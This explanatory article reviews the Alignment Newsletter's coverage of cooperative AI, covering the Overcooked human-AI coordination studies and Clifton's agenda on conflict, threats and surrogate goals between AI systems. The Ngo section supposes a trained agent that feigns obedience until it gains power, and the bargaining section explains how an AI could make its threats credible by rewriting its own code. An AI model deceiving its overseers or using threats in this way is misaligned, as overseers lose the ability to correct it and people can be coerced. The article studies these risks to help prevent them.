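# How the Alignment Newsletter covered cooperative AI and multi-agent safety, 2019 to 2021

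## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what did it mean by "handling groups of agents"?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication that summarised new research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and wrote most of it until July 2022, the date of the last issue in its archive. Much of the research he covered concerned a single AI system and the people who train it, but some involved several parties, such as an AI system working beside a person, two systems bargaining for different owners, or a system that helps people reach agreements with each other. Researchers call this work cooperative AI, or multi-agent safety when the concern is harm. Shah gave it a recurring heading, "Handling groups of agents". An agent, in this literature,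 is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether a program, a robot or a person.

### The publication and its readers

At a seminar of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already had a system for doing this and offered to do it alone. He emailed his colleagues weekly for a little under two months before opening the list to the public. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. By the second issue he had 141 subscribers.

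A year later there were 889 subscribers. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah worked out that the whole field of AI safety, including technical and policy researchers, could account for only 100 to 200 of them. He drew 25 subscribers at random to find out who the rest were, but learned little. The largest group in the sample was six researchers with no public interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The list kept growing without publicity. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers in April 2021. The share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number who did had roughly doubled, to about 950. EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page reports more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022.

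Other people wrote for the newsletter too. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined in autumn 2018, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) lists eight active summarisers by September 2019, all of whom could be paid. By April 2021, more than half of the nine available contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah described what remained as a newsletter about his own views. So "the newsletter's opinion" nearly always means Shah's, unless an entry carries another name.

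Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read the issues aloud for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. Shah also kept a public spreadsheet of every summary, which he considered the main product. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who "incidentally also sends out a changelog". A researcher who came across an unfamiliar paper could look it up there and read the summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper.

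Issues came out weekly for most of the period, and fortnightly in the summer of 2019. After AN #171 (issue number 171) in January 2022 Shah published nothing for more than five months. He apologised in AN #172, explaining that he had been busy and was also a bit tired of writing it. AN #173, dated 21 July 2022, is the last one in Shah's archive of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He had by then moved to the AI company DeepMind, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin has since introduced him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.)

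### How an entry worked

Each entry opened with the title of a piece of research, its authors, and the first name of whoever had summarised it. A summary came next, followed in many entries by a signed opinion. Shah explained how he separated the two in AN #149, in the spring of 2021. In the summary he wrote only what the authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but he kept any that were central to the piece and, as a rule, disagreed with them in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both parts.

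Shah described two kinds of summary. Advertisements, as he called them, gave the problem and the results so that readers could decide whether to read the original. Explanations also covered the key insights, unpacked jargon and added examples, so that readers could skip the original. Over the three years he moved towards explanations and covered fewer items per issue. Some summaries were still advertisements, such as the two-sentence draft entry on Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), which was kept short on the grounds that the post was already a summary.

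In 2019 Shah called the opinions probably the newsletter's key feature. He reasoned that people who write up their own ideas think those ideas are important, and that a researcher who did not do the work can correct for that. In a 2021 survey with 66 responses, readers rated the opinions 3.95 out of 5 and the regular summaries 4.27. Shah also recognized that nobody provided this outside view when the newsletter covered his own work. This matters here because he co-authored the 2019 Overcooked study, on AI partners for people in a cooking game.

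A mild opinion in the public newsletter is also poor evidence that Shah thought well of the work, because he decided at the start to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He voiced his sharper disagreements on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), in emails, and in the version of the newsletter that only CHAI saw.

The same applies to his choice of what to cover. An article had to offer something conceptually new, with decent evidence that it was true or useful, and Shah had to see some way an alignment researcher might use it. He admitted in 2021 that he selected partly for agreement with his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would have picked quite a different set. He advised readers, "Don't treat it as an evaluation of people's work." He added that when he felt lukewarm about a paper, his opinion almost always went up after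 he talked to its authors.

Each issue began with highlights, which Shah chose by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would find the piece useful to read. He wrote that a paper full of practical tips for training systems on human feedback could matter a great deal and still miss the highlights, because many researchers do not work on such systems. By the same logic, a paper on bargaining between AI systems could appear far down an issue without Shah thinking it unimportant.

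### What stood under the heading

"Handling groups of agents" was a subheading in the newsletter's "Technical AI alignment" section. A neighbouring subheading, "Learning human intent", covered work on how a system can find out what people want, so that it pursues the right goal. "Handling groups of agents" roughly meant problems that arise because what each agent achieves depends on what the others do. For example, an AI system could serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) exactly as intended and still end up in a ruinous dispute with another system that served its own principal just as faithfully.

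AN #150, from 2021, is a good example. Shah used the heading for a roundup by Jesse Clifton of recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Summaries of individual posts by Clifton followed, one on how an agent can misread an opponent's reasons for refusing a deal, another on bargainers who start with different understandings of the game they are playing. The issue's main item on the same broad subject, a short article by Allan Dafoe and colleagues on cooperative AI, appeared at the top as a highlight rather than under the heading.

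Coverage was scattered in other ways. Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems appeared in AN #86 under "Technical agendas and prioritization", because Shah had filed it by document type. That issue's title is about debate and experiments with human participants, and doesn't mention the agenda. AN #133 was titled "Building machines that can cooperate (with humans, institutions, or other machines)" after "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a long paper from December 2020. Other relevant issues include AN #118, on priorities "in a world with many AI systems", and AN #169, "Collaborating with humans without human data". These are only examples, and a full count would have to come from the spreadsheet. But a reader who followed only the "handling groups of agents" heading would have missed some of the most important entries.

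### Three kinds of game

Several agents in one place may want the same thing, opposite things, or something in between, and game theory sorts situations accordingly.

In a common-payoff game, the players always receive the same reward as each other. Two friends carrying a sofa down a staircase come close to this. Both want it to reach the bottom undamaged, so they can fail only by not coordinating, such as when one turns left while the other turns right.

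In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A bet between two friends on a football match is zero-sum because one pays whatever the other wins, so neither can gain by cooperating.

Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the owner of a used car will take no less than £4,000 for it, and a buyer will pay up to £6,000. At a price *p* between those limits, the seller gains *p* − 4,000 and the buyer gains 6,000 − *p*. These gains always add up to £2,000, so on price alone the parties are as opposed as the two friends with their bet. But if the sale falls through, both gain nothing, so they share an interest in reaching a deal. If the buyer holds out too long for £4,100, they may both miss out on the £2,000 they could have shared.

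Partners in a common-payoff game may misunderstand each other, which is the problem in the Overcooked study. In a mixed-motive game, players may understand each other perfectly and still lose out through threats, bluffs or a refusal to give way. Clifton's agenda is about this second type of failure, and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" covers both.

### Ngo on training among other agents

Other agents can also matter earlier, while an AI system is still learning. Ngo discussed this in *Multi-agent safety* (2020), starting from the question of what sequence of tasks would teach a program general skills. In zero-sum games such as Go, developers can use self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself and so always meets an opponent of about the right strength. Ngo considered extending this to many agents in a rich simulated world, where each must improve because the others do. Human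 intelligence arose in a somewhat similar way, which he took as a good reason to treat this as a possible route to AGI.

He predicted that the most intelligent behaviour of such agents would have little to do with their reward. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Their developers would care about those skills and hardly at all about the food. This makes it hard to use a common approach to safety, in which people judge whether an agent's behaviour is desirable and reward it accordingly, because it is unclear what desirable behaviour would be in a simulated world.

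The agents might also keep motives they learned in the simulation. Ngo imagined an agent that has learned, over a very long training period, to amass resources. Its developers then give it a little extra training to run a company, where they do not want it to hoard resources. The agent could lose the old motive, or it could infer that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it requires only one further inference, whereas the first requires undoing something that training had reinforced all along.

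Ngo's remedy was to put human instructions into the simulated world during the long early phase, with large rewards for obeying them, and to make the instructions often conflict with whatever else the agents wanted. One commenter replied that Ngo's own argument undermines this proposal, because an agent that already cares about survival and resources could learn to obey only as a way to get them. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that timing would help, and compared starting to teach obedience 20% of the way through training with starting at 99%. Another commenter pointed out that in a population of agents that obey a voice from the sky, an agent could benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food".

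The newsletter's entry covered the post's whole series, *Shaping safer goals*, which Ngo himself called speculative brainstorming. It probably ran in AN #119, "AI safety when agents are shaped by environments, not rewards". A contributor named Nicholas wrote the summary, which included some further proposals. Developers might encourage obedience by pairing a powerful agent that sees little of its surroundings with a weaker one that sees more, so that the powerful agent benefits from following the weaker one's directions. They might use competition between agents only to start the development of intelligence, then switch to simpler and safer training. And if an AGI consisted of many cooperating agents, they could limit its abilities without retraining by reducing the number of agents or cutting communication between them.

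Nicholas agreed that multi-agent safety deserved more attention. He cited OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, in which simulated players with simple objectives learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. That result supports Ngo's prediction about where clever behaviour comes from, but it does not show whether any of the remedies would work. Nicholas said he would find the proposals much more convincing with experiments to support them. Shah called this picture of how AGI might arise "important and plausible", but did not particularly expect any of the ideas to be substantially useful. He was not confident that they would be useless either, and he thought that might be the best to hope for at the time, given how little anyone knew about how interaction shapes agents.

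## What did it report about AI systems that work with people?

By 2019, developers had used self-play to build programs that performed impressively against human experts at Go and at the video games Dota and StarCraft. It was less clear whether self-play could produce a good partner for a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that it usually would not. They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Shah summarised the study in AN #70 (2019) under "Handling groups of agents", first noting that he was its second author. Two years later, he opened AN #169 with a DeepMind paper whose method outperformed the one from his 2019 study.

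### Why a good opponent can be a bad partner

Shah's summary relies on the minimax theorem, which covers two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the highest average score one player can guarantee equals the lowest average score the other player can hold them to. In rock-paper-scissors that score is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, tends to produce such strategies because the copies exploit the program's weaknesses. If the program plays the exact minimax strategy, its average score can't fall below the guaranteed one, even when a human opponent does things the copies never did.

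Real training only approximates that strategy. AN #70 also covered an experiment in which Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to confuse self-play agents in simulated zero-sum contests. These opponents knelt, curled into a ball or twitched in ways that looked random, and the self-play agents played badly as a result.

A common-payoff game offers no such guarantee, even in theory. Suppose two players must choose convention A or B at the same moment, like two people deciding which way to step in a corridor. Each receives 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. A program in self-play can settle on either convention, since both earn 10 with a copy of itself. If the program is then paired with a person who follows A 80% of the time, each player averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the program settled on A, but only 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it settled on B. If the person always follows A, both players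 get 0 when the program settled on B.

A program that has learned the person's habits will always choose A and average 8. One that imitates the person by also choosing A 80% of the time averages only 10 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 6.8, because it sometimes picks B when the person picks A. Tossing a coin would guarantee an average of 5 with any partner, but self-play discourages this because two coin-tossers average only 5 together, while two copies that always make the same choice earn 10.

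Agents trained through self-play can also develop very strange conventions. Carroll and colleagues gave the example of agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human would immediately understand.

AN #70 included another possible solution, from Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, who combined self-play with imitation of the group the agent would later join. In the corridor example, a few recordings of people choosing A would make self-play more likely to settle on A. Shah objected that the method assumes people are in an equilibrium, where each plays as well as possible given what the others do. He said equilibrium players in Overcooked would move quickly around the kitchen and rarely wait, which people cannot do. He still thought the method might work better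 than plain imitation when there was very little human data.

### The kitchen experiment

In the Overcooked study, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Coordination Ring, they must move around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the work. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the pair does best by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

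The team recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the games in half and trained a neural network on each half to predict what a person would do next. They used one of these human models to train agents and the other as a simulated human to test those agents.

The main comparison was between four agents:

- The self-play agent learned by trial and error with itself.
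- The population agent came from a group of three that trained in every pairing, with modified copies of the best agent replacing the worst.
- The imitation agent was the human model itself, put to work as a cook.
- The human-model agent learned by trial and error with the human model as its partner.

In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the agent trained with a human model started with self-play and gradually moved to playing with the model. Agents that trained with a competent human model from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

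The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents of their own type. With the simulated human, they struggled to match even the imitation agent, and the human-model agent did better than both, which is roughly the order in the corridor example. The human-model agent still did worse than an agent trained with the same simulated human used in the test, so a more accurate human model would have helped. The team also tried planning programs in two kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well, but one with the other human model got stuck in loops.

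To test the agents with real people, the team recruited 60 participants on Amazon's crowdworking site. Each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-model agent scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

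The team excluded 41 games, many of them because the person made no effort to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. Including those games weakens the result. The advantage over the population agent still holds, but the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06).

Carroll and colleagues guessed that the effect was smaller with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept carrying soup along one path, and participants learned to keep out of its way, which the simulated human could not learn to do. Elsewhere the agent's habits were harder to work around. In Coordination Ring, it usually moved as if traffic would go in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it waited at the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

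The team also considered whether the human-model agent succeeded because its training was more varied, rather than because the model resembled people. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more varied situations. They thought this explanation unlikely because the population agent should have been more robust than the self-play agent but had the same problem. However, three agents that train together and get replaced by copies of the best one may not be very varied. The team acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

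### Why Shah thought it mattered for alignment

In his opinion in AN #70, Shah gave three ways the work could help, and he expanded on them in a blog post. He warned readers of the post to think of these as rationalisations he came up with after doing the research.

One was that AI systems will need to coordinate with agents unlike themselves. He said this was a broad intuition and that he had no concrete story for it.

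Shah also discussed assistance games, which model alignment as a person and an AI system pursuing a shared objective that only the person knows. He thought these games were extremely hard to solve because the system has to learn what the person wants while coordinating with them, and he suggested working on the two problems separately. The video game Overcooked isolates coordination, since the agent already knows that the goal is to deliver soup. Shah's main uncertainty was whether assistance games are the right approach to alignment, and how much this work matters depends on the answer.

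The last reason was his best guess at how the study would affect safety. He hoped it would get more machine learning researchers to work with real people, so they would discover problems sooner and fix them. He and Carroll (mostly Carroll, he wrote) had therefore worked hard to make the code easy to use. He added that he wouldn't be too surprised if others used the kitchen for a different purpose.

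*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper, shows that complex assistance games can be solved in practice. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without being told the design. The paper still treats an accurate model of human behavior as essential, and cites the Overcooked study on how an assistant can fail without one.

Shah was also right that others would use the environment. Overcooked became one of the most popular tests of coordination, and some researchers have used it quite differently from him. *VS-Bench* (2025), for instance, includes a version of it to test the strategic abilities of AI models that process both images and text. But its popularity is only weak evidence for his theory of impact, because many researchers use Overcooked without involving any people.

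### Fictitious Co-Play

In November 2021, the Alignment Newsletter reported that an agent could do better with people without training on any recordings of them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. Shah was not an author, but he gave feedback on a draft.

The DeepMind team first trained 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they could arrive at different conventions. They saved a copy, or checkpoint, of each agent before training, another when it reached half its final reward, and a third at the end. This produced 96 partners ranging from useless to expert. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

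In a single round of the corridor game, training with a pool split evenly between A and B would not help, because the agent could not tell which kind of partner it had. In Overcooked, however, the agent sees its partner move at every step. If it has trained with partners who go left and partners who go right, it can watch which way its current partner is going and adapt.

The checkpoints made a large difference. With a simulated human, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while a version that trained only with the finished experts averaged 4.7. With untrained partners that acted more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Giving the partners different neural network designs raised the score with the simulated human from 4.7 to 7.0 when the pool had no checkpoints, but brought no improvement when it did. The checkpoints probably helped because people who are new to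 the game often stand still or waste a trip, and an agent that has only worked with experts, who rarely do either, has never had to cope with this.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup (p < .001 against every other type of agent), and participants preferred it to the alternatives. It also moved more than other agents in all but one kitchen, which suggests that it got blocked less often. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

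The human-model approach beat self-play again in this study, replicating the main result from 2019. But its loss to Fictitious Co-Play is not quite a fair test of whether human data is useful, because Strouse and colleagues built their human model from half of five recorded games per kitchen, around a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. The study shows that varied artificial partners are better than a crude human model, but not how they compare with a good one. Strouse and colleagues suggested that combining the two approaches might be even stronger. They also warned that 32 starting agents might be far too few for a more complicated game, and that their method could produce poor partners if people approached a task in a way that its reward did not capture.

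### Training for the task or for something broader

In his AN #169 opinion, Shah contrasted two philosophies of building AI. One is to train a system on exactly the task you care about, as he and Carroll had done by training with a human model. The other is to train it on something more general that hopefully includes the task, as Strouse and colleagues had done. He compared the second to language models such as GPT-3, which learn from text across the internet before anyone prompts them to do a particular job. He thought AI research had mostly followed the first, but that recent years had shown the power of the second.

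He did not consider the question settled. A broadly trained system can be hard to direct at a particular task, so it may do worse at that task than it could have done. For example, GPT-3 might ramble about something else. In Overcooked, a Fictitious Co-Play agent will never learn the quirks of human players, which an agent with human data could in theory use to work faster.

Shah had made a related point in 2019, when a commenter asked whether an AI system could just adapt to whoever it met. He answered that the more kinds of partner an agent must be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. Two people who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" can probably manage it, because each can guess what a person would say. With an arbitrary agent, they would have no basis for a guess. Fictitious Co-Play still did well, which suggests that Overcooked seldom requires such guesses.

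AN #169 also mentions a hybrid approach in which developers train a large model broadly and then train it further on the task they want. This is now the normal way to build language models.

### Was Overcooked testing coordination at all?

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) revisited the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents separately for each kitchen, then paired them with each other. They then repeated the training, but started many of the practice games from situations that had come up when two different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it experienced more situations but had no chance to learn another agent's conventions. The table gives the reported average rewards.

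| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already played well with strangers. In the other three, varied starts helped a lot, and scores with strangers more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents in Overcooked fail mainly because they encounter unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. That conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where the gap between playing with a copy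 and playing with a stranger fell from 118 points but was still 71.

They illustrated the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the number is odd or even, so he can be right every time without any agreement with Alice. Self-play agents in Bob's role still failed with new partners, because they had only learned to read the bulbs that their own Alice used. They needed more experience rather than a convention. In the corridor game, by contrast, an agent can't learn which way a stranger will step, however much it practices in unfamiliar situations.

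Carroll and colleagues' observation that self-play agents do badly with people still holds despite this criticism, since both they and Strouse and colleagues saw it in games with people. Their explanation looks weaker, because the human model may have helped largely by getting agents into messier situations, and may not have got them into enough of those. When Gessler and colleagues tried the agents from the 2019 study, including the ones trained with a human model, a person could stall them in the simplest kitchen by leaving plates on several counters. However, Gessler and colleagues' measurements come from agents playing with other agents, so they don't show how much of the agents' difficulty with people has the same cause.

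Gessler and colleagues also designed six new kitchens in which coordination is harder to avoid. In some of them, only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to tell the other. None of the methods they tried solved the new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 46 with strangers in the simplest one and between 1 and 23 in the other five. In the simplest kitchen, ordinary self-play averaged −55 with strangers (penalties allow negative scores), while self-play agents earned 154 with themselves. They noted that they had used a fairly small pool of partners and that a larger one might help.

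Work from 2026 mostly builds on varied training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the partners, which is close to an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had hoped to run. The resulting agents outperformed earlier methods in the five original kitchens, with unfamiliar agents and with simulated humans. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, imperfect partners also helps agents work with real people and reduces collisions between them. This fits the earlier finding about checkpoints. Teams that included a person still generally scored lower than teams of agents, which the paper attributes to differences in participants' experience.

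Researchers have also become more selective about the kitchen layouts they use. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only three, in which its authors think cooks cannot score highly by each following their own routine. One of these is Asymmetric Advantages, where Gessler and colleagues found that ordinary self-play agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with themselves.

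## What did it make of conflict between AI systems?

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, AI systems that act for different companies or governments may have different goals, which could lead to conflict. In AN #86 (February 2020), the Alignment Newsletter covered a research agenda on this problem, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Clifton asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation involving transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

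AN #86 credits the agenda to the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose research group took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. The copy now on the Alignment Forum credits CLR. CLR considers threats one of the most likely causes of s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). Anyone who wants concessions from an AI system that cares about people can threaten to make people suffer.

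Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so it isn't obvious why intelligent systems would do it. Clifton starts with three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave for war between rational states. States may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or may want something they can't divide.

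Clifton largely sets aside the last explanation, using an argument from Robert Powell, another political scientist. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 20. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead hold a lottery with the same odds, they can expect 60 and 40. But they have to agree on the odds and trust the loser to accept the result, so private information and lack of trust can still lead to war.

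### What the agenda proposed to study

Flo, the contributor who summarised the agenda in AN #86, grouped its topics into four clusters.

The strategy cluster is about who will hold power when transformative AI arrives. Clifton cautions that research on international relations makes it less clear that a world with many powerful systems would be more dangerous than one with a single dominant actor, even though that actor would have nobody left to fight. Clifton also asks which distributions of power are safest and how policy could bring them about.

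The cluster on credibility and bargaining is about when one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Carrying out a one-off threat after the target has refused to give in leaves the threatener worse off, so a rational target should expect the threatener to back down. An AI system might get around this by rewriting its own code so that it can't back down, then showing the code to its target. It could make a promise believable in the same way.

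For the cluster on current AI frameworks, Clifton suggested experiments with existing learning systems. Two agents could bargain in advance over how both should behave, then punish any departure from the agreement. He also asked whether systems that train among other agents will learn to bargain as people do, for example by giving something up to punish unfairness. If so, experiments on people might predict the systems' behaviour better than standard game theory.

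The decision theory cluster covers agents with limited computing power and agents whose choices are linked even though neither agent affects the other. Two copies of a program that face the same choice will decide the same way, so each might have reason to cooperate even if they can't communicate. Acausal trade extends this idea to different systems whose decisions are correlated.

Clifton also warned that the research could backfire, since a better understanding of commitment might make threats more common and more effective.

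### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies players who can see each other's source code. Clifton illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

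In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what would happen if each player submitted a program that could read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the codes match and each player gets −1. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the codes no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets −2. Switching to any other program does no better, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary one-off game.

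The test is fragile, since adding a blank line to one program would make both players defect. Clifton also points out that seeing the code may not be enough. Two robots might show each other programs that return "cooperate" and then press the button for "defect". He asks how agents could verify that the code they see determines the other agent's action, and how they could cooperate when they see only part of each other's code.

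### Surrogate goals

Clifton's agenda also develops a proposal by Tobias Baumann for making threats less harmful. An agent adopts an additional goal, called a surrogate goal, that its principal doesn't really care about. Suppose an AI system that protects people starts to treat the deletion of a meaningless file as being as bad as harm to those people. Someone who wants to extort it can now threaten the file instead.

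Clifton works through an example with two parties, called Target and Threatener. The payoffs below are for what Target really values.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat against either goal, and Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat against the true goal, and Target refuses | −10 | −2 |
| Threat against the surrogate goal, and Target refuses | 0 | −1.9 |

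Without the surrogate goal, the game has two equilibria. In one, Threatener makes the threat and Target gives in. In the other, Target would refuse and Threatener makes no threat. But Threatener may expect the first while Target follows the second, in which case Threatener carries out the threat and Target loses 10.

With the surrogate goal, Threatener still gets 5 if Target gives in but loses slightly less if Target refuses, so it has no reason to threaten the true goal. If the threat fails, Threatener deletes the file and Target loses nothing it cares about. Target can still lose 5 by giving in, so surrogate goals make failed threats harmless but don't protect Target from extortion.

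The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda lists several obstacles to using surrogate goals. Threatener has to believe that Target will act on the surrogate goal, which is hard to show if the system has no easily identifiable goals. Target also has to give in to threats against the file about as often as it would to threats against people, or Threatener may go back to threatening people. If one surrogate goal is useful, Target may want to protect it with another, and so on. Each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so Target could give away much more than it would with only one.

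### The dispute over who should work on this

In AN #86, Flo thought extortion could plausibly play an important part in the worst outcomes, but worried more about AI systems that encounter situations unlike their training and resist correction. Flo was still excited about the focus on cooperation, because it seemed useful in many scenarios and under most value systems.

Shah's opinion in the same issue was narrower. He thought the agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh x-risks (existential risks). An AI system indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer rather than get rid of them, and he saw little reason to expect a malicious one. He saw conflict and threats as the most plausible route to s-risks, and few people were working on them. For people who think s-risks are worse than x-risks but don't dwarf them, he expected other technical safety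 research to do more good because it could deal directly with indifferent AI systems, which he thought were a more likely problem and an easier one to address.

Shah had posted a draft of this opinion under the Center on Long-Term Risk preface to the agenda, where two readers objected. One pointed out that even without conflict, a civilisation spread across galaxies could cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth by spending 0.01% of its resources on simulations that contain suffering. Shah replied that he should have specified the biggest s-risks, where there is widespread optimisation for suffering, but he didn't change the wording in the published version. The other reader said that parts of the agenda also mattered for ordinary alignment, such as the question of when people believe an AI system's commitments. Shah still thought those parts were decidedly less useful than the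 alternatives, but added that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.

The preface makes a broader case than Shah accepted. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cared most about s-risks, but thought the questions were worth studying for people with many different values and beliefs about AI. Clifton told one commenter that he had tried to choose topics that people with other priorities would also find valuable. He points out in the agenda that people using powerful but narrow AI tools could end up in the same kinds of conflict, so the danger doesn't depend on an AI system having goals of its own. By 2021, CLR was describing more cooperative AI as valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future.

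CLR researchers later set out more precisely when technical work on conflict would make a difference. They said it would do so only if advanced AI systems sometimes fight even though fighting harms them, and if ordinary alignment work is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing those fights.

Alignment would not be enough to prevent conflict if, for example, a system trying to do what its overseers wanted locked itself into a bargaining position before anyone understood the consequences. It would also be unnecessary if developers could make even a misaligned system less dangerous, perhaps by changing its training so that it didn't become spiteful.

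The first example is the better reply to Shah, because he compared this work with research on systems that don't care about people, and a system that does care could still bargain badly. But the example shows only that such a failure is possible. The CLR researchers acknowledged that the remaining disagreement was probably about how likely and how large these conflicts would be, and how well the available remedies would work. They also thought the case for their work seemed stronger for people who prioritise s-risks, which is close to what Shah had said.

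### Different equilibria and different priors

In 2020, AN #94 covered a post by Clifton on what could go wrong when two principals with different goals each build a learning agent. Even if the principals agree on a fair compromise, and each agent may punish the other for departing from it, they can still run into what Clifton called the equilibrium selection problem.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or drive on. This table uses the payoffs from Clifton's agenda, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

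| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent 1 drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Agent 1 driving on while agent 2 yields is one equilibrium, and the reverse is another. If each company trains its agent for the equilibrium in which its own agent drives on, both agents drive on and each loses 10, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

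Training agents to be fair doesn't solve this. Suppose the game repeats and both companies teach their agents to take turns. If the agents agree on who goes first, each averages 0. If both expect to go first, they crash in every odd round and both yield in every even round, averaging −5. In the Overcooked study, Shah and his co-authors had worried about people who don't play optimally, but here the agents fail even though each would do well with a partner trained by its own company.

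Clifton's other concern was the prior selection problem. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees new evidence. Say Target would lose 5 by giving in to a threat and 10 if Threatener carried it out. Target should give in if it thinks the chance that Threatener has committed to the threat is more than 50%. Suppose Target puts the chance at 30%, but Threatener believes Target puts it at 70%. Threatener expects Target to give in, so it commits and makes the threat. Target expects to lose only 0.3 × 10 = 3 by refusing, so it refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat.

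If both had used 70%, Target would have given in, and if both had used 30%, Threatener would not have made the threat. Clifton suggested that principals could agree in advance on how their agents should form such beliefs in high-stakes encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because Target would gain by understating its own.

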